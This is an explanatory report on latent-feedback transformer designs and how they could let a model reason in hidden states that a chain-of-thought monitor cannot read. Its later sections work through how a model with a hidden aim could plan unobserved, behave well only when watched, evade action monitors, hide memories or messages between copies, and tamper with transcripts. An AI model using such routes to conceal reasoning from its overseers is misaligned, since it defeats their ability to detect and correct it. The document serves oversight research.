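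| Input to pass 3 | token 1 | token 2 and the pass-2 state from position 1 | token 3 and the pass-2 state from position 2 |

After two passes, the first two positions match what token-by-token generation would give, and each further pass makes one more position match. Later positions are only approximately right, because each has received feedback from just a few steps back. Training uses the model's next-token predictions from every pass, including the first, so the model can still work without feedback.

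Each pass takes about as long as an ordinary training step. A step with one pass took 0.36 seconds, and a step with three took 1.13 seconds. Wang and colleagues therefore trained normally for the first three quarters of each large run and added feedback only in the last quarter.

Training with too few passes can also leave the loop unstable. Models trained with at most two passes broke down when the feedback ran for longer. With 200 billion training tokens, using three passes in 3 per cent of the batches kept the loop stable for 1,000 passes. With 400 billion tokens the same schedule failed, and the researchers had to use three passes throughout the last quarter of training or add some batches with four. They do not know why training with so few passes is enough.

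### What the wider channel improves

The largest runs trained a one-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of the same size on 200 billion, 400 billion and one trillion tokens. They then put all the models through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The table gives percentage scores on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks, with three attempts each).

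| Model | Training tokens | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 billion | 62.9 | 42.4 | 37.2 |
| Ordinary | 400 billion | 68.4 | 46.4 | 44.9 |
| Ordinary | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 47.4 | 50.0 |
| Full-bandwidth, feedback on | 200 billion | 67.9 | 45.6 | 45.1 |
| Full-bandwidth, feedback off | 400 billion | 68.1 | 45.4 | 45.7 |
| Full-bandwidth, feedback on | 400 billion | 70.7 | 49.0 | 46.4 |
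| Full-bandwidth, feedback on, prompt processed twice | 400 billion | 73.1 | 48.8 | 48.8 |

With feedback off, the 400-billion-token model scores about the same as the ordinary one. Turning feedback on, with the same weights, adds 2.7 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on MATH-500, so the improvement in mathematics comes from the feedback itself and not just from the unusual training. On programming, feedback during generation adds less than a point, and a second pass over the prompt helps more.

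The comparison with the ordinary 400-billion-token model favors the new design, because the extra passes made this run use as much compute as ordinary training on 600 billion tokens. There was no ordinary model trained with the same amount of compute. The full-bandwidth transformer did better in mathematics than the trillion-token model, which took more compute to train, but worse in programming. Before instruction tuning, feedback did not reliably help on MATH-500. It also made little difference to writing or following instructions.

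A model that can carry partial results in its hidden state should have less to write down. Before instruction tuning, and without worked examples in the prompt, the full-bandwidth models often gave shorter solutions. Asked for the last nonzero digit of 137/500, one of them wrote out a long division of more than 300 tokens with feedback off. With feedback on, it wrote that 137/500 is 0.274 and answered 4.

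But the saving was small on most benchmarks. On MATH-500, the average answer went from 620 tokens to 607, and on HumanEval, answers got slightly longer. The effect also faded when the prompt contained worked examples and after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect that both make the model go back to writing everything out, because the examples come from models that had to do so. If so, training a model on its own successful answers might keep them short.

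A later design kept some of the saving even after training on written reasoning. In *The Temporal Residual*, Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026) gave each token a second vector beside its ordinary hidden state. Every layer reads a weighted mixture of the two and writes to both, and the second vector carries over from one token to the next. They added this design to an existing Qwen model of 4.2 billion parameters, which took 2,752 new parameters, and trained the modified model on 5 billion tokens. They also gave the same training to a copy without the second vector.

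The version with feedback scored 12.6 points higher on the 2025 AIME and 7.3 points higher on the 2024 exam, with solutions 9 per cent shorter. On AMC 2023, an easier competition, its solutions were 16 per cent shorter. Training with feedback takes about 2.9 times as much computation per token, but the extra computation doesn't fully explain the improvement. After fine-tuning on half a billion tokens, the feedback model scored 3.6 points higher than an ordinary model fine-tuned on 2 billion, even though the ordinary model's fine-tuning used 1.4 times as much computation.

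The result matters for oversight because a developer may not need to build a model around feedback from the start. A separate channel for the returned state seems important. When Cai and colleagues instead added the state to the ordinary input, prediction improved only a fifth as much. They think the first layer of a pretrained network is adapted to token embeddings, and that adding a returned state interferes with them. With the full-bandwidth design, the pretrained model predicted text worse than the ordinary one. They attribute this mainly to the limited data, because models with that design normally learn to use feedback during pretraining, on far more than the half a billion tokens they used.

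### Which layer to feed back

The full-bandwidth transformer feeds back the top hidden state, but that may not be the most useful one, because it is used to predict the next token, which the next position receives anyway. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested other layers in two models. Layer 7 worked best in the 8-layer model, and layer 8 in the 10-layer model. These layers lowered prediction loss by only about 0.004 nats compared with the top layer. The researchers ran each choice once, and they treat differences below 0.003 as too small to count.

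Their own design, Attention Latent Feedback, avoids choosing a single layer. Each layer has two parts, attention and feed-forward, which makes $2L$ parts in a network of $L$ layers. Every part reads the outputs of the previous position from its own level upwards. If $x_{t,l}$ is the usual input to part $l$ and $v_{t-1,i}$ is the output of part $i$ at the previous position, the new input is roughly

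$$(1-\rho_l)\,x_{t,l} + \rho_l \sum_{i=l}^{2L} \beta_i \, v_{t-1,i}.$$

The weights $\beta_i$ sum to 1 and depend on the content of the outputs, and the share $\rho_l$ is learned. (The full formula also rescales the feedback and makes a small learned adjustment to each output.) The model also adds a version of the previous top hidden state to each token embedding.

Xiong and colleagues trained three models with 1.6, 2.6 and 4.0 billion parameters, of which at most 162 million are active for any one token. They also trained full-bandwidth versions of all three, which gives an independent test of that design. In the largest model, average accuracy on seventeen tasks was 45.1 per cent without feedback, 46.3 with full-bandwidth feedback and 47.0 with Attention Latent Feedback. The three versions ranked in the same order on prediction loss at every size. The tasks had short or multiple-choice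 answers, so the results do not show how either design affects long written reasoning.

Most of the benefit came from nearby and intermediate layers. Keeping only the most useful middle layer preserved 40 per cent of what these connections contributed, while keeping the top quarter of layers preserved 21 per cent. The temporal residual showed a similar pattern. All its layers could write to the carried vector, but after training the middle layers wrote the most and the top third hardly wrote at all.

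The economic case for feedback is weaker than these scores suggest. An ordinary transformer of the same size needed 1.38 times as many training tokens to match Attention Latent Feedback, whose extra passes raised the cost of training by about a quarter. A developer free to enlarge both the model and its training data could get a similar improvement by spending that extra money on a bigger ordinary transformer. Feedback is therefore most attractive to developers who are short of data or want a model small enough to run cheaply.

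### The same total depth, a longer hidden path

Wang and colleagues state that latent feedback does not change how total serial depth grows during generation, but Redwood Research counts a scaled-up full-bandwidth transformer among the deepest and most worrying designs. Both are right because they measure depth along different paths.

Suppose a 24-layer model writes 1,000 tokens. Each token depends on the one before, so even in an ordinary transformer the longest chain of dependent steps runs through 24,000 layers. But that chain passes through a written token every 24 layers. Feeding the hidden state back adds a second route, from the top layer of each pass to the bottom layer of the next. The longest chain is still 24,000 layers, but it no longer has to pass through written tokens.

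| Model with 24 layers, writing 1,000 tokens | Longest chain in total | Longest chain without a token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 24,000 layers | 24 layers |
| The same transformer, looped three times | 72,000 layers | 72 layers |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | 24,000 layers | 24,000 layers |

By Redwood Research's rule of thumb, one forward pass of this model has an opaque serial depth of nearly 1,800. Feeding hidden states back across 1,000 tokens raises that to about 1.8 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure would lead to the same conclusion, since it also follows the longest path between readable points.

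The model still writes a token at every step, but its hidden states also carry information directly to the next step. Redwood Research would still count the text as readable, because the model learned to use the hidden channel while it was still learning to predict human text. A person could therefore read ordinary sentences and miss reasoning that happened in the hidden states. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes chains of thought harder to monitor, and propose tools that read the hidden states directly.

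### Do the models use long hidden chains?

These figures describe what the architecture allows. Some evidence about what the trained model does comes from an attempt to rebuild the key-value cache of an old conversation without replaying its tokens one by one.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a few parallel passes were enough to rebuild the cache. They used four solutions to MATH-500 problems, averaging 420 tokens, and compared the rebuilt cache with the original. After three passes, the keys were off by 1.17 per cent and the values by 1.22 per cent. Running 32 passes reduced these errors only slightly. Even when they supplied the exact hidden states from the original run, the errors were 0.99 and 0.95 per cent, because computers round numbers differently when they process positions in parallel. After three passes, the most likely next token matched the original at 99.88 per cent of positions.

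In a rebuilt cache, no chain of hidden steps is longer than three passes, or 72 layers, whereas the original run allowed chains of about 10,000 layers. Since the rebuilt cache gave nearly the same result, the model can't have relied much on longer chains in these four solutions.

The other designs also gain little after the first few passes. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* also reports that two or three passes come close to the exact states when the returned state is added to the embedding. Xiong and colleagues ran their models for 32 passes and found that the second produced most of the improvement in prediction. For the temporal residual, prediction loss changed by only 0.0001 between three passes and eight.

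The replay result also complicates the depth figures. Redwood Research defines a model's depth as that of the shallowest circuit that behaves in materially the same way, ignoring differences such as rounding. If three passes reproduced the model's behaviour on every text, the model would count as only about three times as deep as an ordinary transformer, however much it wrote. Four short solutions can't establish that three passes are enough for every text. The result would also apply to only one set of trained weights, whereas Redwood Research wants a figure that a developer can calculate before training.

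The result is only slightly reassuring, for two reasons. First, the model wrote out its working, so later positions could start from the intermediate results in the text and had little need to carry a long calculation in the hidden states. Second, training used only a few passes, so the model never had to learn a longer chain.

Cai and colleagues fine-tuned their feedback model on reasoning in which filler tokens replaced part of the written steps, then tested it on GSM8K with no visible reasoning. It got 21 per cent right when it answered immediately and 40 per cent after a thousand filler tokens. An ordinary model with the same training did not improve with filler, and neither did the feedback model when the researchers set its carried vector to zero. So the feedback model was using the carried vector for reasoning that appeared nowhere in the text.

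This is the clearest evidence that feedback can move reasoning from written text into hidden states, but the hidden reasoning was still much less accurate than written reasoning, which solves more than 90 per cent of the same problems. GSM8K problems usually take two to eight steps, so the result also does not require a very long chain of reasoning.

### Training can produce longer chains

A controlled experiment with the cup-shuffling task gives a better idea of what determines the length of the chain. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) trained two-layer transformers on lists of at most 16 instructions. Their design feeds back the token along with the model's probabilities for its most likely next tokens.

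| Model and training | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, trained eight times as long | Solved lists of up to 6; guessed from 12 on |
| Feedback, trained one step at a time | Solved every length up to 16 |
| Feedback, trained in parallel on the states of the step-by-step model | Solved every length up to 16; 96 per cent right at 32 and 65 per cent at 64 |
| Feedback, trained in parallel on the states of the ordinary transformer | Solved lists of up to 12; half right at 16; failed beyond that |

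The last two models have the same architecture and number of training steps, and differ only in the states they learned from. Only one learned a procedure that could continue well past the lengths in its training. The three-pass result may therefore reflect how Wang and colleagues trained their model more than what the design can do.

Wang and colleagues also have some evidence that longer feedback can be useful. They gave their model texts that repeatedly set eight variables to 0 or 1, then asked for the latest value of one of them. Feeding the state back only at the last position made the value easier to find in the lower layers, but this helped less when the text overwrote the variables more often. Feedback throughout the text worked best in those cases. The test again used a classifier to find the value, so the model may not have used it to answer.

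Training one step at a time is too slow for pretraining a large model, which probably limits long hidden chains for now. A faster approximation can leave the hidden-state channel useless. When Cai and colleagues trained with two parallel passes, their model had the lowest prediction loss of eight versions when measured with two passes, but in actual use it was no more accurate than an ordinary transformer. Six passes, with backpropagation through the last two, worked much better.

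Long chains are more likely to develop in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate its answers token by token anyway, so obtaining the exact hidden states takes no extra computation. Cai and colleagues stored those states and reused them in training. When they instead approximated the states with three parallel passes, accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 76 to 13 per cent. With the stored states, training was stable, and after 200 rounds the feedback model still led the ordinary one by 4.2 points, down from 7.5 at the start.

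Those runs did not reward the model for hiding its reasoning or for writing less. Penalizing the model for every token it writes would encourage it to carry more information in the hidden states. It is unknown whether that would produce chains of hundreds of hidden steps, but if it did, a replay with a few passes should stop working. Developers could therefore use the replay test to check for long chains during training.

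### Looped models with a shared cache

A model can also acquire a downward route unintentionally. In a looped transformer, each loop normally keeps its own keys and values, so the first loop at a new token reads only what the first loop stored at earlier tokens, and information moves only upwards. Storing separate entries for every loop takes a lot of memory, so engineers have a reason to let loops share them, which can let the first loop read what later loops stored at earlier tokens.

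Geiping and colleagues gave the loops in their recurrent-depth model a fixed number of cache slots and reused the slots in rotation. If a model runs ten loops per token and has five slots, loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on. The previous token has finished all ten loops by the time the next one begins, so loop 1 at the new token reads the results of loop 6 at the old one.

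That result can go through five more loops and reach loop 6 again, where it enters the cache for the next token. Each token therefore adds five loops to the hidden chain. The looped part of Geiping and colleagues' model has four layers, so a chain across 1,000 tokens could pass through about 20,000 layers without depending on what any of the tokens were, even if they were filler. Geiping and colleagues noted that sharing the cache makes the computation deeper than the number of loops.

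In that experiment, the model had little chance to learn to use the shared cache because it was trained without one. A model trained with a shared cache might learn to use it, particularly during reinforcement learning, when it generates one token at a time. The number of loops per token would then not limit its hidden reasoning over a whole text.

OpenAI's assurance about Astra leaves some doubt on this point, and OpenAI has not published how Astra's cache works. Pachocki stated that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This rules out a shared cache of this kind if "depth" includes hidden paths that run from one token to the next, but not if it counts only the steps within a single forward pass.

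## What a model that wanted to plan unobserved would gain

Suppose a model had an aim it would hide from its developers, such as running copies of itself outside their control. The token bottleneck would hinder it only where its planning took more dependent steps than fit into one forward pass. Latent feedback could remove that obstacle, but much of a hidden plan may not need long serial reasoning.

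### The parts of a hidden plan

An employee who intends to steal from a company has to notice when the auditors are there, want the money, work out a method, change it when the locks change, and keep track of how far the plan has got. A model with a hidden aim would have similar tasks.

| Part of the plan | Dependent work when the model acts | Could training supply it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the situation, such as a probable test | Little | Yes |
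| Choosing an aim | Little or none | Yes |
| Working out a strategy | Possibly a great deal | Only for circumstances like those in training |
| Revising the strategy after a setback | As much as the changed part needs | Partly |
| Keeping the plan across steps | Little, but it needs storage | The aim, but not the progress made |

Noticing a test is mostly recognition. A network can weigh the wording of a prompt, the contents of a folder and the neatness of a problem in parallel, within the same few layers. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. A model may also have an aim without reasoning about it at the time, just as a program trained to win at chess doesn't choose that goal again before each move.

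Training can even supply some strategy. A chess player who has memorised an opening can make fifteen good moves without calculating, because other people already worked them out. A model's weights might similarly store the results of long computations. But a memorised opening stops helping once the opponent plays something new. Stored strategy has a similar limit, because a plan that depends on one company's safeguards has to use facts the model learns while it is running.

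A deeper model could also do the long reasoning and pass on the result through training. Redwood Research warns that a shallow model trained on a deeper model's output might acquire skills it couldn't have developed by itself, or couldn't have learned while people monitored its text. Hiding messages in a chain of thought would be an especially worrying example.

A model can keep a plan more easily than it can make one. An aim encoded in the weights persists, and a model that reaches the same conclusion from the same text each time doesn't need to record it. It does need to store any results or decisions it reaches along the way. The key-value cache can hold these without the model writing them out, but at later tokens only layers above the one that computed them can use them.

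Strategy and revision are therefore where the bottleneck should matter most.

### A plan of 10,000 steps

An invented example shows how the bottleneck would expose such work. Suppose a plan takes 10,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and the model can do 50 of them in a forward pass. It needs 200 passes, so intermediate results must get from one pass to the next

$$\frac{10{,}000}{50} - 1 = 199 \text{ times}.$$

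In an ordinary transformer, each of these crossings goes through a written token, so at least 199 tokens must carry part of the plan. The model would probably need more. If each crossing took a 20-token sentence, the plan would take up about 4,000 tokens, a fifth of what gpt-oss-20b writes for a single AIME problem.

With latent feedback, the model could run the same 200 passes of planning while writing unrelated text. Two hundred tokens is about 150 words of English, enough for a reply about train connections. Writing the reply would also use some of the network's capacity. If that halved the steps available for the plan, the model would need 400 passes, or about 300 words.

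| Model | Hidden steps per pass | Passes | Crossings through text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 50 | 200 | 199 |
| Twice as deep | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Ten times as deep | 500 | 20 | 19 |
| Latent feedback | 50 | 200 | 0 |

Looping or stacking more layers would leave less of the model's reasoning in writing, and at some point a monitor might overlook what remained. Latent feedback could remove the written trace altogether without making any single pass deeper.

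The example assumes that a trained model can keep a chain of hidden steps going for 200 passes while writing about something else. No published model has done this. Replaying the full-bandwidth transformer's text in three passes suggests that that model relied little on longer chains.

### Do harmful plans need that much serial thought?

Much of Redwood Research's concern is about what it calls serially loaded tasks, harmful projects that seem to require a lot of sequential thinking. Its examples are starting a rogue deployment inside an AI company, performing well in training to gain power later, and plotting to disempower humanity. A model can compare many strategies in parallel, but eventually it may have to develop one, find its flaws and try again. If it can do little hidden serial reasoning, it has to do this work in its chain of thought.

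The claim that these tasks need long serial thought is a judgement. Redwood Research accepts that models could do some bad things without much hidden reasoning, but hopes that many of the most worrying ones would be difficult without it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a theorem that gives the judgement some support. It concerns Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of planning when actions have uncertain results. A courier crossing a mountain range, where snow may close any road, is in such a process. Let $V_k(s)$ be the best average payoff from situation $s$ with $k$ moves left. Then

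$$V_k(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s') \right],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate payoff of action $a$ and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that it leads to situation $s'$. The courier can't value a position with ten moves left until the values with nine moves left are known. Calculated this way, the plan takes one round of dependent work for every move.

In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that if shallow circuits could solve every planning problem of this kind, they could also solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists think shallow circuits can't do that, so some of these planning problems probably require many serial steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in one forward pass.

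Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that planning is easy to do in parallel when the result of every action is certain. If no road ever closed, the courier could join pairs of short routes into longer ones, much as a transformer can combine instructions for the cups. A plan to deceive people has to allow for how they might respond, so it resembles the harder case, where results are uncertain.

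But the theorem is about finding the exact best plan in problems of any size, and it applies to harmless and harmful plans alike. A model with a hidden aim needs only a plan that works, and a rule of thumb may produce one. The theorem also doesn't give the number of steps any real plan would take. If the 10,000-step plan took only 100 steps, the model would need two passes and one crossing through text, and if it took 50, the model would need no crossing.

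### Keeping more in mind

Latent feedback would also let a model carry a larger working state from one step to the next. If the courier's problem has 1,000 situations, each round of the calculation produces a list of numbers as long as the one used to track the lost walker. At 445 Gemma tokens per round, writing out a plan of 100 rounds would take at least 44,500 tokens.

In theory, the whole list fits into one Gemma hidden state. A real network might have to spread the list over several positions or use less precise values, but it would still need far fewer passes than it would to write the list out.

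A larger working state is a separate gain from hidden depth. It saves time for any planner, including an honest one, and an ordinary model can keep the same information by writing at length. But 44,500 tokens about a forbidden plan are hard to miss, so a larger working state helps with concealment. A model that had to keep its notes short might have to settle on one strategy early. With more room, it could keep several going and drop them as it learned more.

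The same change could make the reasoning harder to decode. Redwood Research expects models with a lot of hidden serial capacity to reason in less human ways, for example by following several lines of thought at once or using concepts that have no word.

### Messages and memories that people can't read

Planning can span several runs or several models. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a report on the future of oversight, based partly on interviews with 25 experts. Taylor, its first author, explains that AI systems currently store memories and communicate with other systems in text, but that later systems might store vectors or keep changing their weights between sessions.

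Stored memory could let a model make a longer hidden plan even if it could do only a few serial steps in each session. If it did 50 steps per session and saved the result as a vector, it would finish the 10,000-step plan in 200 sessions, or less than seven months at one session a day. Redwood Research considers such slow loops somewhat less worrying than feedback at every token, and discusses an alternative measure that would ignore loops that run only once a day or once a week.

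Test-time training, in which a model updates its own weights while it works, could let the model carry unreadable information in those weights. Redwood Research is more concerned about versions in which an outer round of training improves what the model stores there. It thinks the simplest version, which only trains the model to predict the text it has just read, might deserve an exception.

Copies of a model could also exchange hidden states directly. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) points out that passing parts of one agent's key-value cache to another could allow concerning communication while adding little serial depth, because cache entries still lead only to higher layers. The copies could still exchange a great deal of information, since Gemma's cache for a long text can hold more than 2,000 times as many bits as the text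 itself.

For such cases, Redwood Research proposes a second measure, the total computation a group of models does without readable tokens between them. By this measure, a single model with deep latent feedback is close to an ordinary one, because an ordinary forward pass over a long text already does a huge amount of hidden parallel work. If 1,000 copies exchanged hidden states instead of text, the total could be about 1,000 times as large. Redwood Research wants developers to avoid such groups even if they adopt latent feedback, but notes that connecting the copies may be very easy once the models exist.

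*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that when several agents plan together, the discussion behind a decision is spread over many contexts and handovers, so no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. An overseer can later piece together logs written in plain English, but would also have to decode the messages if the agents had exchanged vectors.

### When a short rule is enough

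A model could behave well whenever it might be observed, without any detailed planning. It would only have to judge whether someone was likely to be watching and, if so, do what its developers wanted. Both steps probably fit into one forward pass. According to 凤凰网, AISI found in December that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

This is a serious problem for the argument, because performing well in training to gain power later is one of Redwood Research's own examples of a task that needs serial thought. A model might need a long chain of reasoning to work out that strategy for the first time, but it doesn't need one to follow the strategy afterwards, and training could reinforce the habit until the model no longer went through the reasons. The token bottleneck might then expose the strategy only when the model first worked it out.

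Still, a model that only follows this rule does useful work. To get anything else, it would eventually have to do something its developers would try to stop. How much reasoning that takes depends on the obstacles it faces. For example, an agent with full control of a company's backups could destroy them with one command. Korbak and colleagues expect such cases to become more common as people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks.

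Monitoring a model's actions can lengthen the plan it needs to do harm. Redwood Research notes that if nobody monitored its actions, a model could do harm in some obvious way that took little reasoning. With a monitor on its actions, it would have to think more carefully about how to avoid detection, and in an ordinary transformer some of that thinking may have to appear in the text. Monitoring actions and monitoring text therefore make each other more useful. With latent feedback, the action monitor would remain, but the model could plan around it without that reasoning appearing in the text.

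This protection also weakens as models get better at reasoning without writing. Without a chain of thought, GPT-6 Astra can already do many tasks that take a person several minutes or more. As models improve, they will be able to make more plans without writing them out, and latent feedback would then matter mainly for the longest plans.

### The capacity may go unused

Changing a model's architecture doesn't give it a motive to deceive anyone. A model without hidden aims could use latent feedback for mathematics, which is why developers would add it. The safety argument against the change depends on some chance that a model will have hidden aims anyway.

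Even if the model never used its hidden capacity against anyone, developers would lose evidence. Suppose they start with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model is scheming. They believe that a scheming model's chain of thought would give it away in 80 per cent of long tests, and that an honest model's never looks suspicious. After one clean test, their suspicion should fall to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2 \text{ per cent}.$$

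If latent feedback cut the chance of exposure to 20 per cent, the same clean test would lower developers' suspicion only to 8.2 per cent. These numbers are invented, but an honest model would also be worse off, because passing the test would give its developers less reason to trust it.

A model might also keep writing its thoughts down even if it no longer had to. It would have learned from people who explain themselves, and the first full-bandwidth transformers wrote answers of nearly the usual length on most benchmarks. Redwood Research agrees that the habit could survive but thinks a model would lose it much more easily if its computation didn't depend on the text.

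Ordinary training can already make a model's chain of thought look more harmless. The same weights produce the chain and the final answer, so rewarding answers that look harmless can change both. Developers also use monitors to find training tasks that reward cheating, then repair those tasks. Korbak and colleagues warn that over several training runs this can favour models whose chains the monitor doesn't flag.

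In an ordinary transformer, training counteracts this pressure, because a model that leaves out reasoning it needs will get more answers wrong and be corrected. With latent feedback, the reasoning could continue in hidden states, so leaving it out of the text might not make the answers worse. Astra's shorter chains show that models can lose part of the habit of writing out their steps even while they still need text for their longest reasoning.

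A model with hidden aims might also have its own reason to stop writing them down. Redwood Research compares this with the attack on Hugging Face, where the models were motivated to tamper with transcripts of their activity. That incident is evidence that current models can try to conceal their actions, but hiding a record once takes much less planning than keeping up a long deception.

### Reading hidden states instead of text

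Losing the text would matter less if people could read the hidden states. Investigators could recompute those states from the weights and the saved tokens, and could return to an old case when they had better tools.

The favourable evidence from DiffusionGemma comes from *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). Engels, McDougall and colleagues studied the model's hidden values using mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations.

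Natural-language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in 2026, use a retrained copy of a model to describe the original's hidden states in words. People could then read the descriptions, or an ordinary monitor could scan them.

The words in the autoencoder's descriptions might still encode numbers instead of carrying their ordinary meaning. This risk should be smaller if researchers use the autoencoder as a separate tool and the model doesn't reason through it, because the model's own training then doesn't influence the descriptions.

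Redwood Research thinks this kind of work is worthwhile, but its doubts about replacing the chain of thought are strongest for models that do long reasoning in hidden states, which it expects to be especially hard to interpret. No one has yet trained a latent reasoning model large enough to test this forecast. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) similarly allows that interpretability might one day work as well as reading the text, or better. Until then, it recommends that developers prefer, other things being equal, architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning.

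Some researchers are more optimistic. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) concludes that how well a monitor can follow a model depends more on the structure of the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasons in text or in hidden states. This is better news for developers than for outside evaluators, because a company can examine its own model's hidden states, while an evaluator who gets only transcripts would have no record of the hidden reasoning.

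The forum post *latent reasoning models might be a good thing* proposes that latent reasoning might be better for interpretability and safety, at least in extremely large systems. Its author thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that the main point is false.

How much an overseer needs to learn also matters. A probe is a small classifier that detects one property in a hidden state, such as whether the model represents a statement as false. Taylor reports that developers have started to use simple probes in some products, while more advanced methods remain experimental. A probe could raise an alarm during the 200 hidden passes of the invented plan, but it wouldn't show what the plan was. A readable chain of thought might do both.

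### Where the experts disagree

The experts' disagreements affect nearly every part of this argument. In their May report, *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues conclude from the interviews and the literature that current oversight depends on conditions that are likely to weaken unless developers act. They identify more than twenty ways this could happen and judge newer methods too immature to make up for the loss.

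The experts disagree about whether latent reasoning will replace reasoning in text. If it does, UK AISI expects one of the strongest current sources of oversight to disappear. If models keep reasoning in text, a model that wanted to plan unobserved would have to rely on the computation it can do between tokens, or hide meaning in its text.

They also disagree about how far models will come to use concepts that people don't have, which affects whether anyone could translate hidden states into words. They disagree, too, about whether monitoring a model's actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm. People who think it would be enough have less reason to fear hidden planning, since even a well-planned action can fail. Taylor and colleagues regard action monitoring as a minimum that is insufficient by itself and works best when harmful actions are obviously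 incriminating.

Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, thinks current oversight is fairly good. Overseers can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad, sometimes because the model admits it. When researchers build a model with a hidden goal that it is aware of, they can usually find the goal, for instance by examining the model's internal states. Flaws the model isn't aware of are harder to find. A model that planned deliberately would therefore be among the easier cases today, but these successes come from models that still do their longest reasoning in text.

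Many of the experts thought that, with enough effort, training models to be honest about themselves could become one of the main ways to oversee them as they need to write out less of their reasoning. The experts disagreed about whether that honesty would carry over from training to real use. A model with a hidden aim would also have reason to do well in the honesty training.
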